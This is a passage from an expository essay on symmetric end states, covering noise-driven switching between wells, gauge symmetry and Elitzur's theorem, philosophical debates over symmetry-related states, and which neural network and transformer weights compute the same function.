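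Stirring also makes the definitions agree. A single trajectory now runs through the whole circle, so the circle meets Schenker and Swift's conditions. Arcs no longer count as attractors under Milnor's definition because the ball leaves them.

The matching kind of stability is called stability up to symmetry, or stability modulo a group. *Nonlinear Stability of Relative Equilibria and Isomorphic Vector Fields* (Klajbor-Goderich, 2017) gives George Patrick's definition. A state is stable up to symmetry if, for every region around it that the symmetry maps onto itself, however narrow, every trajectory that starts close enough to the state stays inside the region. On the hat, one such region is the band of points between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1. A trajectory that starts close enough to the state can move anywhere around this band but cannot leave it.

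Klajbor-Goderich proves that a relative equilibrium is stable in this sense exactly when the corresponding point of the quotient is stable in the ordinary sense. The hat's quotient combines each circle around the centre into one state, keeping r and dropping θ. Its rule is r′ = r − r³, with a stable point at r = 1 and an unstable one at r = 0. The stirred and unstirred hats have the same quotient, so the test gives the same answer for both.

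Stability of this kind guarantees only that a system stays near an orbit. A frictionless ball nudged along the trough would stay near it but never settle. Mathematicians call the stability "asymptotic" when nearby states also converge to the orbit. *Orbital stability* (2014) points out that the guarantee also weakens as the group grows, because a larger group allows more drift. On a flat table, some shift turns any position of a ball into any other, so the ball's position is stable up to shifts wherever the ball goes.

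The dynamics sometimes allow less drift than the symmetry would. *Determination of stable branches of relative equilibria of the N-vortex problem* (2023) considers whirlpools on a sphere, whose equations are symmetric under every rotation. If a certain conserved vector is not zero, a stable pattern of whirlpools can drift only by rotating about the axis along that vector.

### How long a choice lasts

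So far the ball has received only occasional pushes, but in most physical systems heat supplies small random kicks all the time. The strength of this noise, D, is defined so that on flat ground the mean squared displacement in any one direction after a time t is 2Dt. The mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time because the kicks are independent and partly cancel.

The trough is flat along its bottom, so the mean squared change in the ball's angle is also about 2Dt. With D = 0.05, the typical change is one radian (57 degrees) after 10 units of time. After 1,000 units, it is 10 radians, or more than one and a half turns. The ball's angle therefore gradually stops depending on where the ball first came to rest. Across the trough, the slope keeps pushing the ball back toward the circle, so its typical distance from the circle stays at about 0.16.

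Two separate wells hold their contents much better. Take a straight slice through the centre of the hat, which gives the double-well potential V = (x² − 1)²/4, with minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height h = 1/4 between them. To cross, the ball needs a run of kicks that happen to carry it uphill against the slope, and each extra bit of height makes such a run less likely by a further factor. The average waiting time therefore grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the noise. Jacobus van 't Hoff first proposed this relationship for the rates of chemical reactions, and Svante Arrhenius later gave a physical justification for it. The more precise formula of Henry Eyring and Hendrik Kramers, which *Kramers' law* (2011) reviews, adds a factor that depends on the curvature of the well and of the barrier. For this double well, the average time to cross is about

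4.4 e^(h/D).

With D = 0.05, the barrier is 5 times the noise, and the ball crosses about once every 660 units of time.

The difference grows much larger when several balls move together. If N balls, each on its own copy of the surface, are locked rigidly together, their kicks partly cancel, and the group moves like a single ball with noise D/N. In the double well, this has the same effect as making the barrier N times as high.

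| Balls locked together | Barrier divided by noise | Time to drift one radian around the hat | Average time to cross between the wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 660 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 98,000 |
| 8 | 40 | 80 | 1,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

If one unit of time is a nanosecond, two balls cross about once every ten-thousandth of a second, and eight balls cross about once every 33 years. The drift around the hat is only four times slower with eight balls than with two.

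This is why only very small magnets flip at a noticeable rate. In a tiny magnetic grain that favours one axis, the atoms line up in one of two opposite directions. If they all have to turn together, the barrier is proportional to the number of atoms. A grain with four times the volume is only about 60 per cent wider, but its barrier is four times as high. If that raises the barrier from 10 units to 40, the larger grain flips about ten trillion times less often. A big magnet can reverse part by part, which takes less energy than turning everything at once, but that barrier also grows with size.

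A quantum system can tunnel through a barrier even without heat. Wallace estimates very roughly that a cubic millimetre of solid with two alternative states would stay in one of them for e^(10²²) seconds, a number with more than a billion trillion digits. For a continuous symmetry, this time grows only in proportion to the volume. By the same rough estimate, the direction of a cubic millimetre would become uncertain by about a radian after about four months if nothing outside disturbed it.

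### Why strict symmetry breaking needs an infinite system

If the barrier is finite and there is any noise, the ball eventually crosses it. Over a long enough period, the ball spends half its time in each well, and its average position is zero, as the symmetry requires. Strictly speaking, the symmetry stays broken forever only if the barrier is infinite, which for locked balls or magnets requires infinitely many parts.

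The state a system settles on depends on whether its size or the time goes to infinity first. *Spontaneous breakdown of the time reversal symmetry* (2015) notes that watching an infinite system for a finite time can give a different answer from watching a finite system forever. Beekman and colleagues compare this to balancing a pencil on a slightly blunted tip. A pencil with any flat area at its tip can stand if it is placed upright enough, but a pencil with any lean will fall if its tip is made sharp enough.

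No real magnet is infinite, so the strict definition would imply that no real magnet breaks a symmetry. Wallace avoids this conclusion by looking at how long a system stays in one state. Suppose we record +1 when the ball is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The long-run average is zero whether there is one central well or two separate ones. But with two deep wells, we can predict later readings from the present one almost perfectly for a very long time, whereas with one well we soon cannot predict them at all. This test works for finite systems and smoothly approaches the strict definition as the system grows. *Criteria for the absence of quantum fluctuations after spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2014) similarly compares the tunnelling time with the period an observer cares about, and estimates that a system of 100 to 10,000 particles is already large enough to treat as infinite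 for practical purposes.

Physicists disagree about what determines which minimum the system settles in. Beekman and colleagues attribute it to an outside disturbance, which can be extremely weak if the system is large. Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, likewise argues that large quantum systems become exponentially sensitive to small asymmetries. *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions* (2026) concludes that the process is not really spontaneous and suggests calling it "subtle symmetry breaking".

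A slight tilt has a stronger effect when many balls are locked together. With a tilt of 0.01 and D = 0.05, a single ball on the hat is only about 1.5 times as likely to be at the lowest point of the trough as at the highest, so it wanders around almost as if there were no tilt. For 100 balls locked together, the ratio is e^40, so they stay near the lowest point once they have reached it.

Wallace objects that an outside influence cannot explain how ordinary iron magnetizes. When iron cools without a strong magnetic field, it divides into regions 10,000 to a million atoms across, each magnetized in its own random direction. A weak uniform field would have lined them all up. A field that varied randomly from place to place could produce such regions, but only if it happened to vary on the same scale we already expect from the iron's internal forces. This is a good argument against a fixed external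 field as the general explanation, but random thermal motion could still determine each region's direction, as it would for a ball balanced on top of the hat.

The number of attractors in a noisy system depends on the time scale. Ruelle's definition gives two for the double well, as it did for the square-root program, because it considers only arbitrarily small nudges. But heat supplies kicks of a fixed typical strength, which eventually carry the ball across. Over a day, the eight locked balls have two end states, and they will almost certainly stay in the one they are in now. Over ten thousand years they cross about 300 times, so one can reliably predict only that they will be in one well or the other.

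## Are equivalent end states one state with two labels, or different states?

A half-turn can relate two descriptions of one state or two different physical states. Turning a city map upside down changes where each street appears on the page, but no street moves. Turning a bar magnet upside down makes a compass beside it swing round, so the magnet's physical state has changed. Before asking whether two equivalent end states form a single goal, we therefore have to ask whether there are two end states at all.

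The electric potential is like a position on the map. Only differences in potential push charges, so adding 100 volts everywhere changes nothing measurable. Physicists call a transformation between descriptions of the same physical situation a gauge symmetry. The full theory of electromagnetism has a much larger gauge symmetry. Its potential has four components, and adding the rates of change of any smooth function of place and time to them leaves the electric and magnetic fields unchanged.

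Friederich (2011), in *Gauge Symmetry Breaking in Gauge Theories*, explains why physicists regard this as relabelling. Suppose the added function is zero until noon and varies afterwards. The original and altered potentials are identical until noon and then differ, though both obey the equations. If the potential were a physical thing, its past would not determine its future. Treating the two versions as one history removes the problem. This argument does not apply to the magnet, because a magnet that pointed up until noon and down afterwards, with nothing to turn it, would disobey the laws of physics.

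A local symmetry can vary from place to place, while a global one must be the same everywhere. Local gauge symmetries are redundancies on most accounts, but some global symmetries are too. Friederich's example is an ideal gas so cold that all its atoms share one quantum state. The description of the gas includes an angle, but changing the angle doesn't change any measurable prediction. A magnet whose atoms can point in any direction within a plane also has a circle of lowest-energy states, but a compass would point differently in each. The circle represents one physical state of the gas and infinitely many of the magnet, so the shape of an attractor does not determine how many physical states it represents.

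### Elitzur's theorem

In *Impossibility of spontaneously breaking local symmetries* (1975), Shmuel Elitzur argued that a system cannot spontaneously break a local gauge symmetry. *Mean Field Approaches to Lattice Gauge Theories* (2025) states the result as a theorem that any local quantity changed by the symmetry must average to zero.

*Historical and other Remarks on Hidden Symmetries* proves this for a simple gauge model and compares it with the Ising model of a magnet. In the Ising model, each point of a grid has an arrow that points up or down, and the energy is lower when neighbouring arrows agree. Flipping every arrow leaves the energy unchanged, but flipping just one usually changes it. In the gauge model, each line between neighbouring grid points has the value +1 or −1, and the energy depends only on the product of the four values around each square. Flipping the signs of the four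 lines that meet at one grid point leaves the energy unchanged, because each square touching that point has two of those lines on its border and so keeps the same product.

To look for spontaneous symmetry breaking, physicists apply a weak field that favours one value, make the system very large, and then reduce the field to zero. In the Ising model, even a field that contributes only a hundredth of the thermal energy per arrow can determine the direction of a large magnet, because the contributions add up across all the aligned arrows.

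In the gauge model, flipping the four lines at a point changes the field's contribution to the energy by at most 0.08 times the thermal energy, so an arrangement is at most 1.08 times as likely as its flipped partner. This limit holds for a grid of any size because the four lines can flip without any others having to flip. As the field goes to zero, the ratio goes to 1, so each line becomes equally likely to be +1 or −1 and its average goes to zero.

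### What the Higgs field settles on

Elitzur's theorem rules out the spontaneous breaking of a local gauge symmetry, which is how the original papers of 1964 presented the Higgs mechanism. In the popular picture of that mechanism, the Higgs field, which gives several elementary particles their mass, rolled off the central bump of a potential shaped like a Mexican hat early in the universe's history and settled at one point in the trough.

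The row of balls on Mexican hats, with springs pulling neighbours towards the same angle, helps to explain what is wrong with the picture. Turning one ball stretches the springs on either side of it. Now give each spring an adjustable setting a, the difference in angle at which it is relaxed. The energy of the spring between balls 1 and 2 becomes

(θ₂ − θ₁ − a)²/2.

If we turn ball 2 by 30 degrees, we can keep every spring's energy the same by raising this setting by 30 degrees and lowering the next spring's setting by the same amount. We can do this for each ball separately, so we can describe any state of the row with every angle at zero and all the information in the settings. The angle of a ball is therefore only a label, unlike the stretching of the springs, which is physical.

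The balls stand for the Higgs field and the spring settings for the gauge field. With ordinary springs, a very gradual turn along the row takes almost no energy, which produces the Goldstone mode. With adjustable springs, changing the settings cancels the turn and leaves only the stretching. A wave of stretching requires energy however long its wavelength, which in particle physics means the corresponding particle has mass.

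Friederich quotes the philosopher John Earman's complaint that a "genuine physical property like mass cannot be gained by eating descriptive fluff". In this classical picture, the mass comes from the field's distance from the centre of the hat, not from the angle. No gauge transformation changes that distance, which sets the stiffness of the springs.

Physicists often write down a definite direction for the Higgs field. They can do this after fixing a gauge, which means adopting a rule that selects particular descriptions from each orbit. A global symmetry may remain, and the field can then break it spontaneously. But *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021) points out that whether the symmetry counts as broken depends on the choice of gauge, and calls the standard account misleading. Friederich also finds that where these leftover symmetries break does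 not generally match the boundaries between physical phases.

The dispute continues. *Global Gauge Symmetry Breaking in the Abelian Higgs Mechanism* (2025) discusses an account in which breaking a global gauge symmetry does produce the massive fields. The known proofs of Elitzur's theorem also use a grid in place of continuous space. Still, on the simplest reading of the theorem, the Higgs field's circle of minima is one end state, and the field does not settle at a particular point on it.

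### Leibniz's shifted universe

Philosophers have asked whether states related by a symmetry are always one state described in different ways. If a universe were exactly like ours but with everything three metres to the left, all the distances between things would be the same, so nobody could notice the difference. An argument associated with Gottfried Leibniz uses this case against the belief that points of space exist in their own right, because that belief seems to imply that the two universes are different.

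Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, report a widespread consensus that states related by a symmetry are one state under two descriptions. This is sensible for the shifted universe but seems absurd for a magnet. The laws are symmetric under rotation, so pointing up and pointing down would be the same state, and a hard disk, which stores data in the directions of tiny magnetic regions, could not store anything.

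The philosopher Joanna Luc distinguishes between interpreting a model as an entire possible world and interpreting it as part of one. The consensus is plausible only for entire worlds. Rotating one magnetic region on a hard disk changes its relation to the device that reads the disk, but rotating the whole world, including the disk and the device, changes no relations between things.

An infinite magnet that fills the universe is a harder case. If nothing exists besides the magnet, there is nothing relative to which it points up, so up and down would not be different worlds. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems. A review for Scholarpedia* (2012) describes each lowest-energy state of an infinite system as a physically disjoint realization, but this only means that no process confined to a finite region can turn one into another. A magnetized universe would still differ from an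 unmagnetized one, which has no direction.

Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, rejects the consensus even for entire worlds. He argues that a symmetry only gives us a motive to treat two models as one state, and that we are entitled to do so once we can say what reality they share. He thinks this is easy for the shifted universe, because we can regard a point of space as just a place in a pattern of distances, and the pattern is the same in both universes. The electromagnetic potential needs more work, because it can be constant in one description and vary in another. The shared reality in that case is the electromagnetic field, and seeing this requires a different formulation of the theory.

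Møller-Nielsen's argument is strongest for absolute velocity. Adding the same velocity to everything in a Newtonian universe changes nothing observable, but Newton used absolute velocity to explain acceleration, which has visible effects, such as water climbing the sides of a spinning bucket. Anyone who denies that absolute velocity exists therefore has to say what acceleration is. Physicists can now do this using Galilean spacetime, a structure that includes acceleration but no absolute velocity. Without such an account, Møller-Nielsen would count two universes that differ only in absolute velocity as different, even though no experiment could distinguish them. He accepts that this consequence is undesirable but denies that it is absurd.

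*Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity* (Jacobs, 2022) separates two versions of the demand. The weaker one requires only an account of what exists, and the stricter one also requires mathematics that expresses it directly. Even the weaker version is useful for end states, because anyone who claims that two of them are really the same should be able to say what the one state is.

### Removing the labels or keeping them

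For the square-root program, one candidate is the value of x², which replaces x in the quotient. In *Sophistication about Symmetries*, Dewar (2019) calls this kind of replacement "reduction" and argues that it has drawbacks.

His simplest example is a world that contains only gloves, each either left-handed or right-handed. Swapping the handedness of every glove is a symmetry. A reduced theory drops the words "left" and "right" and describes only which gloves match. Two gloves have four labelled arrangements (both left, both right, and two mixed ones), but only two in the reduced theory, matching or not matching.

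The reduced theory has to assume facts that the original theory explained. For example, if glove A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. In the original theory, this follows from the meaning of matching, which is having the same handedness. The reduced theory has no left or right, so it needs one axiom for this fact and another for the fact that at least two of any three gloves match.

Dewar's alternative, which he calls sophistication, keeps two classes of gloves in each world but denies that there is any fact about which class in one world corresponds to which class in another. The original world and its swapped version are then isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure, and represent a single possibility. One way to get this result is simply to declare symmetry-related models isomorphic. Dewar admits that this might seem far too easy, and that we would also like a direct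 description of the structure the models share.

Bradley and Weatherall (2026), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, argue that sophistication with such a direct description does not differ importantly from reduction. March and Read (2025), in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, propose treating both as relations between two theories instead of properties of one. This disagreement does not affect the count of possibilities, since two gloves have two arrangements on either approach.

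For Leibniz's universe, sophistication means keeping the points of space but denying that there is any fact about which point in one universe is which point in the other. This approach would be wrong for a single magnet in a laboratory, because the laboratory already fixes which direction is up. The same limitation applies to the gloves, because swapping only one turns a matching pair into a mismatched one, even though swapping every glove preserves all the matches.

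### Symmetry and detection

Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, argues that a symmetry of the laws bears on what exists because it shows that some features are undetectable, and that we should, other things being equal, prefer theories without undetectable features.

Suppose a device built to detect absolute rest correctly displays "at rest" for a body that is not moving. If everything in the universe had an extra five miles per hour of northward velocity, the body would be moving. But the laws would still hold, and the relative positions of all objects, including the marks on the display, would be the same. The device would still display "at rest", so it cannot detect absolute rest.

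The same reasoning shows that nobody could detect Leibniz's shift. A magnet's direction is still detectable, because a compass that stays put responds when the magnet turns. Dasgupta also thinks we should stop believing in an undetectable feature only once we have a satisfactory alternative theory. Newton did not know of Galilean spacetime, so Dasgupta thinks Newton's belief in absolute velocity was reasonable.

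This argument works only if the transformed universe looks the same as the original, which a purely mathematical definition of symmetry does not guarantee. One such definition counts any transformation as a symmetry if it turns histories that obey the laws into histories that also obey them. This would include a transformation that swaps a universe containing a single particle at rest with one containing ten moving particles and leaves every other universe unchanged. The two universes are plainly different, but the swap still counts as a symmetry. Fletcher, discussing Gordon Belot's work, explains that combining this definition with the principle that symmetry-related histories are equivalent would make all possible histories equivalent.

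Dasgupta concludes that the definition of a symmetry must mention what observers can detect. Baker, in *What Are Symmetries?*, proposes instead that a theory includes a stipulation about which of its models represent the same possibility. This avoids the absurd result, but for end states the difficulty becomes deciding what to stipulate.

The symmetries that relate attractors are mathematical in the sense that causes this problem, because the definition requires only that they turn trajectories into trajectories. This guarantees that the two attractors behave alike, but they may still be distinguishable. For example, anyone can see whether a ball is in the left well or the right one.

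### Galileo's ship

Greaves and Wallace offer a test that does not require settling these disputes. It starts from Galileo's observation that experiments in a ship's closed cabin give the same results whether the ship is standing still or moving steadily. Someone who looks out of the window can tell the difference, because the ship's velocity relative to the shore is different in the two cases.

The test divides the world into a subsystem and its environment, and applies a symmetry to the subsystem alone. Sometimes the result is the same world under a new description. For example, turning one ball in the row with adjustable springs and correcting the two neighbouring settings leaves all relations unchanged. Greaves and Wallace call such a symmetry interior, and it cannot have observable consequences of this kind.

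The ship gives a different result. The cabin and the shore are each internally unchanged, but the relation between them has changed, so there are two physical states. Likewise, turning a magnet in a laboratory leaves its internal workings unchanged but reverses its direction relative to the bench. Under this test, Leibniz's shift cannot produce a second state, because it moves the whole universe, and there is nothing outside the universe for it to move relative to.

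Sometimes the transformed subsystem no longer fits its environment, so the environment has to change too. Michael Faraday lived inside an electrically charged cube and found that his candles and electrometers behaved normally, because the charge had raised the electric potential by the same amount throughout the interior. But the potential has to match at the boundary, so raising it inside required a change outside, namely the charge on the walls.

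This last example is controversial because the potential belongs to a local gauge symmetry. Brading and Brown hold that local symmetries have no direct observable counterpart like Galileo's ship. Greaves and Wallace disagree, and also cite an experiment that splits a beam of electrons in two. Shifting the phase of one half has no detectable effect within that half, but it changes the interference pattern when the halves recombine. Both sides accept that the pattern changes, but they disagree about whether the gauge symmetry explains the change. Friederich, in *Symmetry, empirical equivalence, and identity*, builds on Greaves and Wallace's framework but derives the opposite conclusion about local symmetries from assumptions he finds plausible.

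The row of balls has a counterpart to the split beam. If we turn the first five of ten balls by 30 degrees without changing any settings, the springs within each group of five are unaffected, but the stretch of the spring between the groups changes by 30 degrees. So an angle that is only a label when we consider one group alone can still contribute to a physical difference between the groups.

The test also shows that the square-root program has two end states, because if we replace a stored +√2 with −√2 and leave the rest of the computer alone, a later instruction to print the number produces a minus sign. But the answer depends on which states we are describing. Certain reorderings of a neural network's weights change the stored numbers but not the function the network computes, so they are a redundancy if we are describing only the function.

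### Three kinds of equivalent end states

Once we know that two end states are physically different, it is a further question whether the difference matters. This gives three possibilities.

| Equivalent end states | Effect of transforming only the end state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One state with two labels | No relation changes | The angle of one ball in the row with adjustable springs |
| Different states, equally good | Some relation changes, but the result is just as good | Which pole of a magnet holds a note to a steel door |
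| Different states whose difference matters | Some relation changes, and the result is better or worse | Which end of a compass needle is its north pole |

A magnet holding a note to a steel door and a compass needle can each be magnetized in either of two opposite directions. The note stays up either way because both poles attract steel, but a compass needle magnetized the wrong way round sends a hiker south instead of north. To tell whether two equivalent end states are one state with two labels or different states, we have to know what the end state is for and what surrounds it.

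The surroundings must stay fixed when we compare the two results. If somebody reverses the needle's magnetization and also repaints its tips to match, the compass works as before. This shows only that reversing both together makes no difference. The direction of magnetization still matters if the paint stays the same.

It also matters whether anything will interact with the end state later, and over what period we judge the result. The direction of a magnet in a drawer may be irrelevant until someone puts a compass beside it. End states that are equally good separately may also not be equally good in combination. Suppose two copies of the square-root program must each find any number whose square is 2. Either root is acceptable for each copy, but if another program adds their answers, the total is about 2.83 when both are positive, about −2.83 when both are negative, and zero when they differ.

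## Which neural network weights compute the same function?

A neural network computes a function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula for that function. Training usually starts from random weights and uses some form of gradient descent to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. It ends at one list of weights, which may contain billions of numbers, but many other lists give exactly the same function.

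### Swapping two hidden units

A very small network takes one number x, passes it to two hidden units, and combines their results:

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂x + c₂).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a, and d is a constant. Suppose d = 0, the first unit has a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, and the second has a = −1, b = 0.5 and c = 1. When x = 1, the first unit contributes 2 tanh(1) = 1.523 and the second contributes −tanh(1.5) = −0.905, so the output is 0.618.

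If the two units change places and each keeps its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, the output is the same for every x because the network adds the same contributions in the opposite order. The outgoing weights have to move too, because exchanging only the incoming weights and biases changes the output at x = 1 to 2 tanh(1.5) − tanh(1) = 1.049.

Reversing the signs of all three of a tanh unit's weights also leaves its contribution unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If the second unit has a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = −1, it contributes tanh(−1.5), which is −0.905 as before. Each of the two units can have either set of signs, and the units can be in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equivalent settings. This agrees with the counting rule for copies of an attractor, since the group has eight members and only the one that does nothing leaves these weights unchanged.

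For n tanh units, the number of equivalent weight settings is 2ⁿ × n!, where n! is the number of ways to order n things. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) gives 3.7 billion for ten units. A layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 orderings, without counting signs. The numbers for separate layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for three such layers at 10^3498 and compares it with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

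Finding all the permitted reorderings in a larger network is harder, because some parts have to move together. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, wrote a program that finds them from a network's code. In GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, it finds 301 sets of internal coordinates that can be reordered independently of each other, with between 64 and 3,072 members each. Multiplying together the number of orderings for each set gives about 10^140,000 permitted reorderings. They also point out that an earlier hand-made representation of such models allowed some reorderings that change the function and excluded some that preserve it.

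### Sussmann's theorem

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the reordering symmetry in 1990 and asked whether these simple changes were the only ones that preserve a network's function. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that only reorderings and sign changes preserve the function of a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

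*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists Sussmann's four ways a network can fail this condition. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero contributes nothing, and one with an incoming weight of zero contributes only a constant that could be added to d. Two units with the same b and c can be merged into one, and so can two units if the b and c of one are the negatives of the other's.

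Letting x be a complex number helps show why the theorem holds. Two such formulas that agree for every real x also agree for complex x, and tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite at certain complex values of x. The closest of these to the real line are π/(2|b|) directly above and below −c/b. They are 1.57 above and below 0 for the first unit in the example, and 3.14 above and below −2 for the second.

Now suppose that two minimal networks compute the same function, and consider the unit with the largest |b| in either network. Another unit becomes infinite at this unit's closest point only if it has the same b and c, or the same b and c with both signs reversed. The other network must therefore contain such a unit, with a matching outgoing weight. Removing both units and repeating the argument eventually pairs every unit in one network with a unit in the other.

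A network with spare units has many more equivalent settings. Suppose the example had a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero. Its b and c wouldn't affect the output, so they could change gradually until they equal those of the first unit. The outgoing weight could then move gradually from the first unit to the third, with the total held at 2, which would leave the first unit as the spare. Three such moves can swap two units, as one might swap the contents of two cups using a third, and the function stays the same throughout.

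Farrugia-Roberts proves that when a network of this type is not minimal, such paths connect all its equivalent settings. If at least half of the units are spare, a path of seven straight segments can connect any two of them. The equivalent settings then form one connected set rather than separate points, like the trough of the Mexican hat. Only a vanishing fraction of all possible weights have units that are exactly spare, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that training does not pick weights at random and may favour these simpler solutions.

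Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks of any depth in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993). Randomly chosen weights almost always satisfy their conditions, which exclude cases such as weights of zero or pairs of weights whose ratio is a simple fraction.

### Rescaling and training

Many networks use a simpler unit called a ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weight and bias by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve.

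The uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks are less complete. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys results showing that some of these networks have further, hidden symmetries. For example, a ReLU with an incoming weight of zero always returns zero if its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one bias into the other. In experiments the survey reports, hidden symmetries became rarer as networks got wider and more common as they got deeper.

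Rescaling also affects training. A tiny network that multiplies its input by x and then by y has error (xy − 2)² when the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. Doubling x and halving y leaves this error unchanged, but gradient descent does not share that symmetry. If gradient descent moves continuously, x² − y² keeps its starting value, so a run from (1, 1) ends at (1.414, 1.414), while a run from (2, 0.5) ends at (2.149, 0.931). Both end points double the input, but neither run can reach the other's end point.

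*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that a network trained by gradient descent can have more independent continuous symmetries than independent conserved quantities of this kind, whereas in much of physics every continuous symmetry has a conserved quantity. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two 2 × 2 matrices has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. Independent conserved quantities, however, always produce independent symmetries.

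Reordering units and changing signs, unlike rescaling, preserve distances between sets of weights, so they are also symmetries of gradient descent. If the distribution of random starting weights is unchanged by these operations, training is equally likely to produce each of the eight versions of the small network. As Ainsworth and colleagues put it, only the random seed determines which equivalent version a run reaches.

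### The larger symmetries of transformers

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word). These vectors make up the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its results to it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes several ways to change a transformer's weights without changing the function it computes.

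An attention layer carries information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. The layer adds up the heads' results, so their order doesn't affect the output, and twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways.

Each head also has symmetries of its own. It converts each token's vector into three shorter ones, called a query, a key and a value. The head scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If the query is (3, 1) and the key is (2, 4), the score is 6 + 4 = 10. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key gives (6, 1) and (1, 4), and the score is still 10.

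More generally, one can mix the entries of the queries with any invertible change of basis and make a compensating change to the keys. Both changes can go into the head's weights, because those weights produce the queries and keys.

The value and output matrices have the same freedom. The head averages the tokens' values, weighted by the scores, and the output matrix maps the average back to the residual stream. We can apply any invertible change of basis to the values and undo it in the output matrix, because changing the basis before averaging gives the same result as changing it afterward.

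These symmetries are continuous and large. Each query has 64 numbers, so the change of basis is a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096 entries that can vary independently. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads of this size, and each allows one change of basis between query and key and another between value and output. Its weights can therefore move in about 1.2 million independent directions without changing the function.

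One can reorder the hidden units of the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, as in the small network. Finally, one can rotate the whole residual stream, provided that every matrix that writes to it includes the rotation and every matrix that reads from it includes the reverse. All the layers share this single rotation, whereas each head's change of basis is independent of the others.

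The rotation also has to be compatible with normalization, which adjusts the size of each vector before it enters a layer. The simplest version divides a vector by a measure of its length, and it is compatible because rotation does not change lengths. Li and Shen show how to convert the common versions to this form by moving their adjustable settings into the neighbouring weights.

### How position encoding shrinks the group

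Attention as described so far ignores word order, so transformers need a way to encode position. The original transformer adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026, ICML) shows that adding this pattern leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged, because it only shifts the input.

Many recent models use rotary encoding instead. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart the tokens are. Suppose the distance between two tokens corresponds to a quarter turn, which takes the key (2, 4) to (−4, 2). Its score with the query (3, 1) is −12 + 2 = −10. Now suppose we double the first entry of the query and halve the first entry of the key before rotating. The query becomes (6, 1) and the rotated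 key becomes (−4, 1), so the score is −24 + 1 = −23. The doubling and halving no longer cancel, because the rotation mixes the key's entries.

A change of basis still cancels if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Within each pair, this allows only rotating both entries together and scaling them by the same factor. For queries with 64 entries, the freedom between query and key falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The freedom between value and output stays the same, because rotary encoding does not affect the values.

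Tran and colleagues prove that the remaining group is complete for a single attention layer with rotary encoding. If two such layers compute the same function, some combination of these changes turns one set of weights into the other. The theorem requires that no two heads in a layer compute the same scores and that the matrices have full rank, so they discard no more information than their shape requires. Almost all weights meet conditions of this kind, so for generic weights the group accounts for every equivalence. The proof relies on the fact that heads with different scores cannot cancel one another out, which is similar to the fact behind Sussmann's theorem.

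The paper also argues that with less redundancy, the same number of weights can represent more functions, and that this helps explain why rotary encoding is popular. The first claim follows from the mathematics, but the second holds only if the extra functions are useful.

In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) find the same complete symmetry group for standard attention and likewise find a smaller one for models with rotary encoding, such as LLaMA and Qwen.

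A complete description of which weights compute the same function in one layer does not provide one for a whole transformer, because two deep networks might divide the same computation among their layers differently. Tran and colleagues knew of no complete description for deep models. Nguyen and Montúfar have since given general conditions under which complete descriptions of the parts extend to a multilayer network.

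### Symmetries that hold only on some data

A data-dependent symmetry preserves the output only for particular inputs, whereas all the changes so far preserve it for every input. In the small tanh network, suppose we care only about x = 1, where the output is 0.618. We can raise the second unit's incoming weight from 0.5 to 1.5 and compensate by raising the first unit's outgoing weight from 2 to 2.107. The output at x = 1 is still 0.618, but at x = −1 it changes from −1.985 to −1.143.

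In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) generalize this trick. They show how to change one hidden unit while preserving the network's outputs on k chosen inputs, by adjusting the outgoing weights of k other hidden units. This works as long as the responses of those k units to the inputs are independent. They also built a system that searches for symmetries automatically by training a separate neural network to propose weight changes. The training penalizes changes that alter the outputs being preserved or that fail to combine like the elements of a mathematical group.

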